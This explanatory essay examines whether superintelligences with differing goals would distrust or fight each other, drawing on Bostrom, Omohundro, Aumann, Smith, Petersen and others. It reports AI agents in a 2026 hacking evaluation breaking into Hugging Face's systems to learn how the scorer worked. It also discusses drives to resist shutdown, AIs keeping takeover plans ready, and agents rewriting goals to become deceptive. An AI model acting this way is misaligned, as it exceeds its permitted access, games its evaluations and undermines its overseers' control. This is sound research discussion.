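# Would superintelligences with partly different goals distrust and fight one another?

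## The question and the ideas it rests on

The question of whether superintelligences with partly different goals would distrust and fight one another belongs to the theory of advanced artificial agents and draws on game theory, moral philosophy and the study of war. Two such systems might know the same physics and so agree on how much energy a star gives off, how fast a probe can travel and what resources it takes to run a mind on a computer. Both might want to fill the galaxy with happy minds, but one cares about how many minds there are and the other about how long each one lasts. A star that powers one plan can't power the other. The two systems might agree to divide the stars, or each might conclude that it had better destroy the other while it still can.

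### Terms

A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds humans in nearly all kinds of reasoning and planning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing such agents. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which does not imply wisdom or kindness. He allows that an agent could be superb at planning yet lack the ability needed to grasp moral facts, if there are any.

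A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal, such as resources or survival, is something the agent wants because it helps achieve another goal. Long lives are a final goal for one of the two agents above, and the stars are an instrumental goal for both.

A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. To compare risky plans, the agent multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The sum is the plan's "expected utility", and the agent picks the plan with the highest one. Suppose an agent scores a galaxy run wholly to its liking at 1 and a worthless one at 0. If victory in a war would bring the first and defeat the second, a war with even odds is worth 0.5 to the agent, before subtracting anything for the damage the war would do. The agent should prefer a treaty that it scores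 at 0.6.

In a 2008 lecture, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the standard argument for expecting a superintelligence to have a utility function. He describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will travel in circles, spending money on every leg and never ending up better off. Competitors can profit from such a flaw, so a system able to rewrite itself has reason to remove it before they do. By a theorem of economics, the limit of this process is an agent that behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Bostrom is more cautious, arguing that an agent that expects to meet no one who would exploit it, or that declines to bet, loses little by being somewhat incoherent and saves some effort. The utility function is therefore an idealisation, but it allows exact statements about how much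 two agents disagree.

Distrust is the probability, written *q*, that an agent assigns to another agent attacking or cheating it. An agent can distrust another without disliking it. For example, *q* can be high even when their goals nearly match, if the agent cannot observe the other's preparations. It can also be low for a rival whose goals the agent hates, if that rival is too weak to attack.

Costly conflict is an outcome that is worse for every party than some other outcome available to them. Suppose two equally strong agents fight over a stock of resources, each caring only about its own share, and the war destroys a fifth of the stock. Each can expect half of what remains, or 0.4 of the original, whereas an equal split without a war would have given each 0.5. A conquest in which the victor loses nothing is not costly conflict, even if the loser is ruined, because any outcome that spared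 the loser something would have left the victor with less. This limit of the definition matters to a weak agent, which may have more to fear from such a conquest than from a costly war.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "conflict" on its own in much the same way. They apply it to any outcome among agents with partly clashing interests that could be made better for at least one agent without making any other worse off. This includes lawsuits and the exhaustion of a shared natural resource as well as warfare. They sort groups of agents by whether their goals are identical, overlapping or completely opposed, and use "conflict" only for the overlapping case. When goals are completely opposed, one side's loss is always the other's gain, so no outcome is bad for both. Agents with identical goals can still fail together, but Hammond and colleagues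 call that miscoordination and expect it to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. They don't expect the same of conflict, which greater capability may make worse.

### Instrumental convergence

The question grew out of an argument about single machines. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) described tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". For example, a chess-playing robot would have reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It would also have reason to acquire computing power, matter and energy, which would help it play better, and its goal would give it no reason to avoid hurting others in the process. Finally, it would have reason to protect the goal itself, because a future version that wanted something else would stop playing.

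Four years later Bostrom gave this idea its usual name and a more careful form. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. He dislikes calling these "drives" because the word suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He paired this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

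Even a modest final goal can give an agent reason to seek a lot of resources. In Bostrom's example, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check and recheck that there are 32. Each check is less useful than the last, but the agent has a reason to continue as long as it gives up nothing to get the resources and has no better use for its time.

An early objection concerns what it means for a machine to have a goal. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of options that its designers gave it to search. That space contains moves on a board but not seizing a power station, however much computing power the program has. This is right about chess programs, but the objection is much weaker against an agent that can act in the world at large, which is the kind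 Omohundro had defined at the start of his lecture. By 2026, AI systems had come closer to that kind of agent in practice. In July of that year, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a hacking evaluation went well outside the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates such systems, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

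Bostrom himself states a more serious limit for the case of two superintelligences. His boldest conclusion, unlimited expansion into space, is about a superintelligence that faces no significant rival. Where an agent suspects that equals exist, he writes, strategic considerations complicate its instrumental reasons in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend". An agent that arrives late may find every accessible resource already taken. Rivals also create new instrumental goals, only some of which give an agent a reason to attack. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists preventing anyone from building a powerful competitor among an AI's likely aims. Bostrom, by contrast, describes an agent that loses good deals because no partner can trust it. It might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal and let others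 verify the change.

### Three kinds of convergence

"Convergence" can mean that different agents come to the same beliefs, the same final goals or the same conduct. Arguments about superintelligence often shift between these meanings, but an example of two machines working in a river valley is enough to distinguish them.

- **Beliefs alone.** Both machines know exactly what a dam would do to the valley. One wants a lake there and the other wants dry land, so one builds the dam and the other tears it down.
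- **Final goals alone.** Both want a lake. One thinks the water is escaping at the north end and the other thinks it is escaping at the south, so they dig in different places.
- **Conduct alone.** Both build the dam. One wants a lake and believes that the dam will hold, while the other wants a flood downstream and believes that it will burst.

Instrumental convergence is a thesis about how agents act, and acting alike can cause conflict. Two agents that both try to collect all the energy in a region clash because they act alike. Whether their final goals are alike is a separate question. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents share a goal in the relevant sense only if they rank outcomes the same way. Two athletes who each want the same medal therefore do not share a goal, while teammates who win or lose together do. A goal that mentions its holder, such as "that I rule", is a self-referring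 goal. A thousand agents could hold this goal in exactly the same words and still disagree about who should rule.

Shared final goals also don't guarantee that agents will act well together. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two language models in simulated traffic. They had trained one to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as is the convention in America, and the other to pull over to the left, which they describe as the convention in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now outdated, and a superintelligence would presumably resolve the mismatch at once if it had time to communicate. But the failure does not depend on the models being unintelligent, since each followed a sensible rule and the two rules were incompatible.

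### Four links

The inference from "they want slightly different things" to "they will fight" has four links:

1. The final goals of superintelligences stay apart, at least in part, even when the agents agree on the facts.
2. The remaining difference matters: each agent would find a world run by the other much worse than one it ran itself.
3. That difference breeds distrust, with *q* high enough to change what the agents do.
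4. Distrust brings costly conflict.

A "no" at any link breaks the inference. Someone who gave each link a 70 per cent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain about 24 per cent. Conflict is still possible if the chain breaks. The traffic simulations went wrong without any difference in goals, and two agents could also fight because their human owners ordered them to.

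The four links are easy to confuse because a vivid picture of rival machines tends to include them all. An example from AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* helps to separate the first two. One agent wants all things to be red, and another wants all things to be cubes. Their final goals differ, but a universe of red cubes would satisfy both completely, so the difference does not matter unless something else, such as a shortage of energy, means that each project might fail. How much a difference in goals matters therefore depends partly on what else is in the world.

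Much of the disagreement is about the last link. According to *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, powerful agents with divergent goals overwhelmingly settle into cooperation for mutual benefit, avoidance of conflict, or indifference. This view is compatible with the first three links. A fictional scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), shows how that might look. Three AIs with different goals, two of them armed with biological and conventional weapons, divide outer space in shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent and design a fourth AI to enforce the deal. The two armed AIs get more than their strength would justify because the third is averse to risk and to the deaths a war would cause. They keep their takeover plan ready in case the treaty fails. The AIs distrust one another throughout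 but don't fight an all-out war. The story is not evidence that events would go this way, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the same project, comments that the sequence feels a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic to him.

### Two expectations and the evidence for them

Some writers expect agents with different goals to fight until only one goal is left, since each agent stands to lose nearly everything if a rival goal shapes the universe. Others expect a negotiated merger. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* draws on a thought experiment by the essayist Scott Alexander, in which a paperclip-making AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war against a thumbtack-making AI, which has a 40 per cent chance. They avoid the war by replacing themselves with one successor that pursues both goals, weighted 60 to 40.

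No superintelligence exists, so all the evidence is indirect. Much of it is philosophical argument, which can show that a combination of intelligence and goals is possible but is poor at showing how likely that combination is. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the existing case for such goals intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to put it into mathematical form. Selection arguments concern which goals would survive competition among many agents, and their conclusions depend on what the competition rewards. Formal models of bargaining and trust give exact results, but only for agents that fit the models' assumptions.

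The remaining evidence comes from observing states and current AI systems. States are powerful agents with partly different goals and no ruler above them, and they have a long record of both war and restraint. But they consist of human beings, and no government can directly inspect another's intentions, as one AI might conceivably inspect another's code. Experiments with current AI systems involve artificial agents, and researchers can repeat them and change one condition at a time, which is impossible with historical wars. However, these systems learned from human writing and usually play for stakes that exist only in the game, so a peaceful or violent result may reflect that training more than anything a superintelligence would share.

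## Whether reasoning from the same facts leads to the same goals

The first of the four links is the claim that superintelligences' final goals would still differ, at least partly, even if they agreed on the facts. Better reasoning clearly resolves some disagreements. If one engineer thinks a dam will hold and another thinks it will burst, they can test a model, and one of them will change her mind. It is less clear whether reasoning would lead two superintelligences to agree on every question of fact, or whether agreeing would affect what they want.

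### Agreement on the facts

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (1976) proved that two agents must assign the same probability to an event if two conditions hold. First, they have the same prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. Second, their current estimates of the event's probability are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The result holds even if the agents have seen quite different evidence.

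Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two agents consider every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, while the other gets tails and puts it at one third. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. If each has made several tosses and doesn't know how many the other made, one exchange may not be enough, because an estimate of two thirds could come from a single head or from three heads in four tosses. But if they keep revising and announcing their estimates, they will end up with the same number.

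Two agents can each know the other's estimate and still disagree. In Aumann's example, a number from 1 to 4 is drawn, each equally likely, and two agents estimate the chance that it is either 1 or 4. The first learns only whether the number is in the lower or the upper half, and the second learns only whether it is 4. If the number is 1, the first agent's estimate is one half and the second's is one third. Each can work out the other's estimate, but they still differ because the second agent can't rule out that the number is 3, in which case the first wouldn't know the second's estimate.

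The agents can reach the same estimate by telling each other their current ones. The second agent announces "one third", which reveals that the number is not 4. The first then repeats its estimate of one half. If the number were 3, the first agent would have lowered its estimate to zero, so the second learns that the number is 1 or 2 and changes its own estimate to one half.

Both premises are hard for potential enemies to meet. Aumann notes that agents who tell each other their estimates gain common knowledge of them only if they trust each other. The theorem therefore can't show that two rivals would come to trust each other, because it already assumes that they trust each other's reports.

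Equal priors matter just as much. Suppose one machine starts out thinking every bias of the coin is equally likely, while another strongly expects heads, as if it had already seen eight heads in a row. Both watch the same ten tosses, which come up five heads and five tails. The first machine then puts the chance of heads at 6/12, or 50 per cent, and the second puts it at 14/20, or 70 per cent, though neither has made a mistake. After a thousand tosses, half of them heads, the estimates would be 50.0 and 50.4 per cent, so plentiful evidence can gradually remove the effect of different priors.

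Some differences in starting beliefs persist even when agents see the same evidence. Suppose a third agent has kept every treaty for a century, either because it is honest or because it is waiting for a chance to strike. Both explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, so the record doesn't favour either. If one machine began by giving the second explanation a 1 per cent chance and another gave it 30 per cent, they still hold those estimates after the century. Distrust, *q*, is an estimate of this kind, unless the agents can find other evidence, such as the third agent's code.

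The economist John Harsanyi held that perfect reasoners would have the same priors, because agents who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann observes that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree heartily, which might count against Harsanyi, although such people may also suspect each other of bias. Two superintelligences would have less reason to suspect each other of reasoning badly. But their priors would come from the designs and training data their makers used, and Harsanyi's argument about what reason permits does not predict what separate engineering teams will produce. Superintelligences would probably agree about the energy of stars and the speed of probes, where evidence is plentiful, but agreement about each other's intentions is much less certain.

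### From facts to goals

Superintelligences could agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire. In the coin example, the two machines nearly agreed after a thousand tosses because both were trying to predict the same coin. But if one machine wants a lake in a valley and another wants dry land there, neither desire is a prediction, so no observation counts as evidence against either.

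If Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot motivate, then the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, is almost obvious. But Bostrom does not rest the thesis on Hume, and he gives three ways it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override the motivation such a belief produced. It might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Or a system might plan extremely well with inner workings so alien that nothing in them corresponds to what humans call beliefs and desires.

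He also concedes that a very unintelligent system may lack the memory for very complex goals, and that an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Agents may also choose to change their final goals. For example, one might want to become compassionate, and another might delete part of its utility function because storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth.

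Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence, which he distinguishes from rationality in the richer sense some philosophers use. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except when they fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning. An agent that fails to grasp moral facts could be too, even if those facts would motivate anyone who grasped them.

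These qualifications make the thesis hard to refute but also weak, since it is only about which agents are possible. Bostrom adds in a note that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy in practice. It also doesn't establish how likely two superintelligences are to want different things. Someone could accept the thesis and still expect the final goals of real superintelligences to converge because of how such agents think or come into being.

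### The desires of fully rational agents

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* that reasoning itself would lead agents to the same goals. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) restated the argument and explained where he now thinks it went wrong.

Smith holds that people can reasonably criticise one another's final goals as well as their choice of means. A person is open to criticism if she fails to want something she would want if she imagined it vividly, if her desires are not suitably general, or if they don't form a coherent and unified set. Two people can pass these tests and still want quite different things, so Smith adds a further requirement. A desire escapes criticism only if every possible being whose beliefs and desires escape criticism would share it. He includes all possible beings because he doesn't want moral truth to depend on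 accidents, such as all actual people happening to want nothing but pleasure. If this requirement could be met, any two superintelligences that reasoned without fault would have the same final goals, whoever had built them.

Smith proposed that moral argument produces this agreement. People who think carefully about ethics compare general principles with judgements about particular cases and revise whichever they find less convincing, a method that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. A coherent person who comes to believe that something is worth wanting will begin to want it, so if good reasoners come to agree about what is worth wanting, they will come to want the same things. Smith saw signs of this in history, where moral argument has tended to produce agreement and has ended disputes that once looked permanent. He expected more agreement as religious influence declined and people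 became better at critical thinking.

The blog post *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) supports Smith by comparing desires with beliefs about what is true a priori, meaning what people can know by thought alone. According to the post, anyone who expects coherent thinkers to agree on a priori truths has just as much reason to expect them to agree in their desires. Many people assume that two fully rational agents could keep different desires, because where each ends up depends on the desires it started with. But people can also start with different a priori beliefs, so the same reasoning would imply that they might never agree on those either.

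This is a good argument against someone who thinks that only desires depend on starting points. It is weaker against someone who accepts the example of the two machines and the coin, because perfect reasoners with different priors can also keep disagreeing when the evidence doesn't favor either view. Mathematicians, who deal in a priori truths, can check a proof line by line against rules that both sides accept, but Smith's reasoners have no comparable rules for checking a desire.

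Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, pointed out that agreement in desires could mean several things. Two agents might agree completely about what each has reason to do, given what each wants, while wanting entirely different things. Smith also needed their desires to have the same content when described from each agent's own point of view. In this sense, two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves have the same desire. Sobel notes that if all fully rational agents desired only their own pleasure, that would be a simple case of the convergence Smith had in mind.

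But those goals would be self-referring, so agents that share them would still want different outcomes. Two superintelligences could meet Smith's requirement and still compete for the galaxy's stars. Smith expected the shared moral desires to be more generous, such as a desire that people flourish, but the requirement alone doesn't ensure this.

Smith could accept that rational people would go on having different tastes. A beer drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit the local wine bar. Sobel replies that people don't treat all their preferences as tastes. He quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he came to like it, but who wanted not to be cruel even if he came to want cruelty. Gibbard calls his opposition to cruelty an ideal. Final goals would converge fully only if all rational agents agreed about which of their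 preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and also held the same ideals. A superintelligence with a fixed utility function would be a hard case for Smith, because it would treat its final goal as an ideal and protect it, like Omohundro's chess-playing robot.

Sobel also doubts the historical evidence. Much of the moral argument that produced agreement in the past contained errors of fact or logic. Some of it was aimed at people in no position to object, and much of it took place between people who already shared a moral education and vocabulary. Much also relied on religious authority, which Smith expects to fade. Smith needs a series of cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because the arguments were good. Even then, agreement among actual humans would not be enough. If it were, as Sobel remarks, people could make themselves right by killing dissenters.

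*The Intellectually Modest Criminal*, another reply to Smith, calls the requirement that all possible rational beings agree "deceptively strong", because moral facts could then exist only if the agreement were unanimous. Predicting that two superintelligences will share a final goal requires much less, since they could share it even if some other possible agent rejected it. A philosopher who describes one perfectly rational criminal has therefore refuted Smith's general claim, but has not shown that any two actual superintelligences would disagree.

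Smith now accepts that his original argument failed. He illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names allude to Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both reason superbly, and each considers the other's premises and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total good, and Shcanlon becomes a contractualist, who thinks morality rests on principles that people could justify to one another. To show that one of them had reasoned badly, Smith would have to say which premises deserve belief. He can't define these as the premises that lead to moral truth, because he was relying on the agreement of ideal reasoners to show that moral truth exists.

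Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. He says that some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A good parasite succeeds in living off its host, and a good agent is good at knowing the world and satisfying its desires. He believes that moral duties for every agent capable of reflection follow from this standard. He has argued that an ideal agent would want to help others exercise these abilities and would want not to interfere with them.

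If the argument works, two ideal agents would each have a reason not to attack the other, whatever else they wanted, because both would want not to interfere with each other. But a superintelligence need not be ideal by this standard. Smith counts great white sharks as agents even though they can't understand reasons for action, and this doesn't make them worse hunters. A superintelligence would presumably understand such reasons, but even a thorough understanding might not lead it to act on them.

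### Goals that an agent has to learn

Smith's arguments are about agents that already have final goals. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, considers how a superintelligence would get a final goal. Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program. It leaves unclear whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips in a computer simulation, or clips that could never hold paper because the agent has turned all the paper, and all the people, into more clips. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so Petersen concludes that a superintelligence with a goal of any complexity would have to learn what the goal is. Bostrom had already accepted this for goals based on human values.

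Petersen argues that an agent can learn a final goal by making its goals and beliefs coherent. An agent can learn an instrumental goal by checking whether it helps with some further goal, but learning a final goal seems impossible. If the agent corrects the goal by some further standard, then meeting that standard was its real final goal all along. If it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma". He proposes that the agent adjust its tentative goals and its beliefs to fit one another, treating none of them as beyond revision. For example, it would need to repair a goal that both requires and forbids tiny paperclips, or one that calls for a material that doesn't exist. In his view, coherence is definite enough to guide such repairs but too formal to count as a goal itself. People seem to revise their goals in a similar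 way, and most readers think Scrooge has learned something when he comes to value cheer over money.

Coherence doesn't make an agent ethical, at least not obviously. Petersen cites Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. He therefore adds an argument about identity, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its own future selves. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street about a woman called Hortense, who has the same indifference to future Tuesdays as Parfit's man. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. She knows that she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her there. She is less like one agent than like two agents at war.
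2. For software, the line between a future self and a descendant is blurred, because programs can copy themselves, split and swap memories. An agent made of software should therefore count as a successor anything that carries its goals forward.
3. The same reasoning applies to the past. The agent's human designers aimed it at their goals, just as it aims its successors at its own, so their goals help to determine what its goal is.
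4. The designers' goals are connected in the same way with the goals of other people. An agent that is still working out what it wants would have to make all these goals cohere, and Petersen thinks that doing so plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

Petersen thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that his conclusion is right and superintelligences would automatically be ethical. His argument doesn't cover an agent whose goal is simple enough to need no learning, such as making as many objects as possible of a given alloy, shape and size. He is inclined to think that no real superintelligence could have such a simple goal, but he isn't sure. He writes that if one could, "we would still be in serious trouble".

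The fourth step is the hardest to accept. An agent that can't draw a sharp line between itself and its copies can still tell which of them want paperclips, and that may be the only distinction it cares about. Petersen answers that an agent still learning its goal has no settled goal by which to sort others. But it would have tentative goals from the start, and Shinger and Shcanlon show that two careful reasoners can each take account of the other's premises and still reach different conclusions. The claim that complex goals need reasoning is also open to doubt. Evolution gave animals complicated desires without any animal reasoning about whether they were the right ones, and training might do the same for an AI system.

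### The axiom of rational convergence

Smith and Petersen both hope that enough good reasoning would bring agents to want the same things. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject this hope in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They call it the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that rational agents with ample time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, would ultimately converge on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. The axiom covers beliefs, final goals and conduct all at once, and is far stronger than anything Aumann proved.

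Leibo and colleagues compare the assumption that rational agents converge to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Geometers who accept that axiom get the geometry of a flat plane, and those who replace it get other geometries that are just as consistent, including one in which parallel lines meet. Leibo and colleagues suspect that a theory of AI safety can likewise be consistent with or without the assumption of convergence.

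Their main example of a proposal that makes this assumption is coherent extrapolated volition. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people we wish we were. Leibo and colleagues object that this treats people's actual disagreements as noise to filter out and gives an imagined agreement authority over what people want now. They would rather assume that disagreement is permanent and rely on courts, legislatures and habits of compromise to keep it peaceful.

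Petersen notes that his own argument ends up close to the same proposal, although Yudkowsky meant designers to build it in, while Petersen's superintelligence would arrive at it unaided. If two developers both built it in correctly, their systems would share a final goal even if no moral truth binds every rational agent, because both would work from the same people's wishes. This requires the procedure to have only one possible result. If the result depended on which human opinions a system considered first, two correct implementations could end up with different goals. People also disagree about whether ideal reflection would bring human values into agreement.

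Leibo and colleagues argue against the axiom with evidence about humans. Some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. Different cultures take fairness to mean equal shares, shares according to need, reward for effort, or respect for rank. Standards of evidence vary too, and people can't reliably tell which of their own rules are essential to cooperation and which are only local. They conclude that nobody should assume convergence even on what people ordinarily call facts, though they accept that better information can resolve some disputes.

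This evidence is weaker for superintelligences on some questions than on others. Humans inherit many practices whose workings they don't understand, so a society can keep a useless rule alongside a useful one for centuries. A superintelligence could test far more of what it inherited, so a lasting dispute between two of them over physics would be surprising. A lasting dispute over fairness would be less surprising, because none of the four views of fairness contains an obvious factual error that better science could reveal. But no human has ever reasoned under the ideal conditions the axiom describes, so human history can't refute the axiom. Leibo and colleagues present their rejection of it as a choice of axiom, and they regard where human conversation eventually leads as an empirical question.

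By contrast, *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) relies on the conjecture that the opinions of intelligent agents converge to the truth as their intelligence approaches infinity, but doesn't argue for it. In this proposal, isolated superintelligences judge whether others among them are aligned, roughly meaning safe to release, and no human checks their verdicts, so they need to mean the same thing by "aligned". The paper does give some support for a narrower claim, that systems that can't communicate would struggle to agree on a false definition because there are infinitely many to choose from. Negozio compares them to students who falsely claim that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. If the professor asks each student separately which tyre it was, they will probably give different answers.

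Greater intelligence would not by itself produce agreement. The agents in Aumann's theorem reason perfectly, and they still need equal priors and trust in each other's reports. Even agreement on what "aligned" means would not guarantee shared goals, because a superintelligence could know exactly what the word means without wanting to be aligned, just as a historian can know exactly what a medieval knight considered honourable without wanting to live that way. Negozio's conjecture needs another premise to lead to shared final goals, such as Smith's earlier view that there are truths about what is worth wanting and that a coherent agent who believes them will have matching desires.

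### Two superintelligences of separate origin

Suppose the superintelligence that wants as many happy minds as possible and the one that wants happy minds to last come from two developers who have never worked together. If the two systems have the same priors and believe each other, they will agree about how many minds a given star can support and for how long. They will probably also agree in Sobel's weaker sense, in which each knows what the other has reason to do, but they would still have to decide how to use the star.

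The orthogonality thesis doesn't predict whether superintelligences would go on disagreeing. Bostrom suggests predicting what a superintelligence wants by looking at where its goals came from. The best guide is its designers' intentions if they succeeded in building in a goal, or a particular person's motives if the system is a copy of that person's brain. Two systems can share more or less of their origins. If both were trained on much the same human writing, they might start out with similar goals, and researchers have begun to look for such similarities in current models.

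Smith's original argument implies that both systems would reach the same view about number and length if they reasoned without error. His newer argument is compatible with a more limited result, in which they still disagree about the star but neither interferes with the other.

Petersen's prediction depends on whether the two systems are still learning their goals. If both are, each would take into account the other's goals and those of both developers, and they might well arrive at similar compromises between number and length. If one has a simple, fixed goal, the argument doesn't apply to it, and that is enough to keep their goals different. Petersen's estimate of 30 per cent is for superintelligences in general, so the probability that both would be ethical is not 30 per cent of 30 per cent. If his argument is sound, it should cover both systems, provided that both have goals they need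 to learn.

Leibo and colleagues would plan for a lasting disagreement and focus on rules for living with it. Negozio's conjecture implies that if there is a truth about whether number or length matters more, the two systems would agree on it, although the system that turned out to be wrong might not change what it wanted.

The first link looks more likely than not to hold when two agents begin with settled, different final goals. Smith has withdrawn his original argument, his new one concerns agents that meet a standard a superintelligence might not meet, and Petersen gives his own conclusion less than even odds. Partial agreement is also possible. A moral truth might rule out torture without settling whether more minds are better than longer lives. Two superintelligences that understood and acted on this truth would agree on much of ethics but still want to use the same star for different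 purposes.

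## Whether competition and bargaining would draw goals together

Two superintelligences that can't persuade each other to share a goal might still come to share one because of how other agents treat them. Other agents may attack an agent whose goal alarms them and help one whose goal reassures them, so an agent can have a practical reason to change its goal. Competition could also make some goals more common without any agent choosing to change, if agents with those goals survive longer or copy themselves more.

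### Rewriting a goal to influence others

An agent normally has good reason to keep its final goal, like Omohundro's chess-playing robot. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, study the exceptions. They give three conditions that account for most cases in which an agent would want to rewrite its utility function:

1. The agent expects to do better after the change, as measured by its old function.
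2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The first condition is probably enough by itself, but it will rarely hold without the other two. It can be met because other agents may react to what an agent wants as well as to what it does. If they reacted only to what it did, the agent could apparently take whatever course of action was best by the old function and leave the function alone. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a gun and a brain scanner who will shoot unless his victim's goals change. Nothing the victim does while keeping the old goals will help.

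A promise is a more ordinary case. Suppose an agent wants help from Alice and offers to reward her afterwards. The help is worth 10 to the agent, and it would lose 3 by giving the reward. Once Alice has helped, the agent gains nothing by rewarding her, so she expects no reward and refuses. But if the agent visibly adds to its utility function a penalty of 5 for breaking its word, it loses less by rewarding her than by breaking its promise. Alice then helps, and the agent gains 7 by its old function instead of nothing.

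Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can also rely on reputation. Miller and colleagues argue that the ability to rewrite goals makes reputation a weaker guarantee, because an agent could cheat one partner and then rewrite itself to win back the trust of the others. An agent will also look suspicious if others know it could make itself honest and it hasn't.

An agent can sometimes gain by becoming more stubborn or less honest. If two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. But if both have changed themselves to feel this way, both get nothing. Honesty can also be a disadvantage. Suppose a castle is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and only raid the fields if it can't tell which it faces. A defender that can't lie will say its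 castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer weakness from its silence, and the defender loses the castle half the time. If the defender is a known liar, the attacker learns nothing from what it says, so the defender loses only some crops.

### Strong and weak orthogonality

The orthogonality thesis does not specify the agent's environment, so Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions. Strong orthogonality is the claim that in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. Weak orthogonality is the claim that more or less any such pairing is compatible in some environment.

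The weak version of the orthogonality thesis requires that a superintelligence that wants only paperclips could exist somewhere, such as alone in a galaxy. The strong version also requires that it could go on wanting only paperclips among powerful rivals who can see what it wants. Miller and colleagues reject the strong version, though their argument does not affect the weak one. They argue that a more intelligent agent will probably understand game theory better and see more reasons to change its goal, so its goal will depend partly on its intelligence.

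### From a dominant agent to extreme competition

How far an agent would change its goal depends on its competitors. Miller and colleagues consider three environments. In the first, one agent is far more powerful than all the others. It doesn't need to care how they treat it, so it keeps its original goal.

In the second environment, an agent faces a few rivals strong enough to matter. It will probably change its goal somewhat, but the rivals need not end up with similar goals. One might come to value honesty because it needs partners. Another might come to value revenge to deter attackers, although this can make conflict more likely. Two allies might each adopt half of the other's goal, but other pairs would make different bargains.

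A series of such bargains could destroy the goal they were meant to serve. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker agree to value both products equally. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The paperclip maker has now voluntarily changed its goal twice and wants a universe without paperclips. It could have prevented this by making the first change on the condition that it would never accept a later one that was worse by its original goal. Agents that took this precaution would tend to keep some trace of their original goals, which limits how far bargaining can make them alike.

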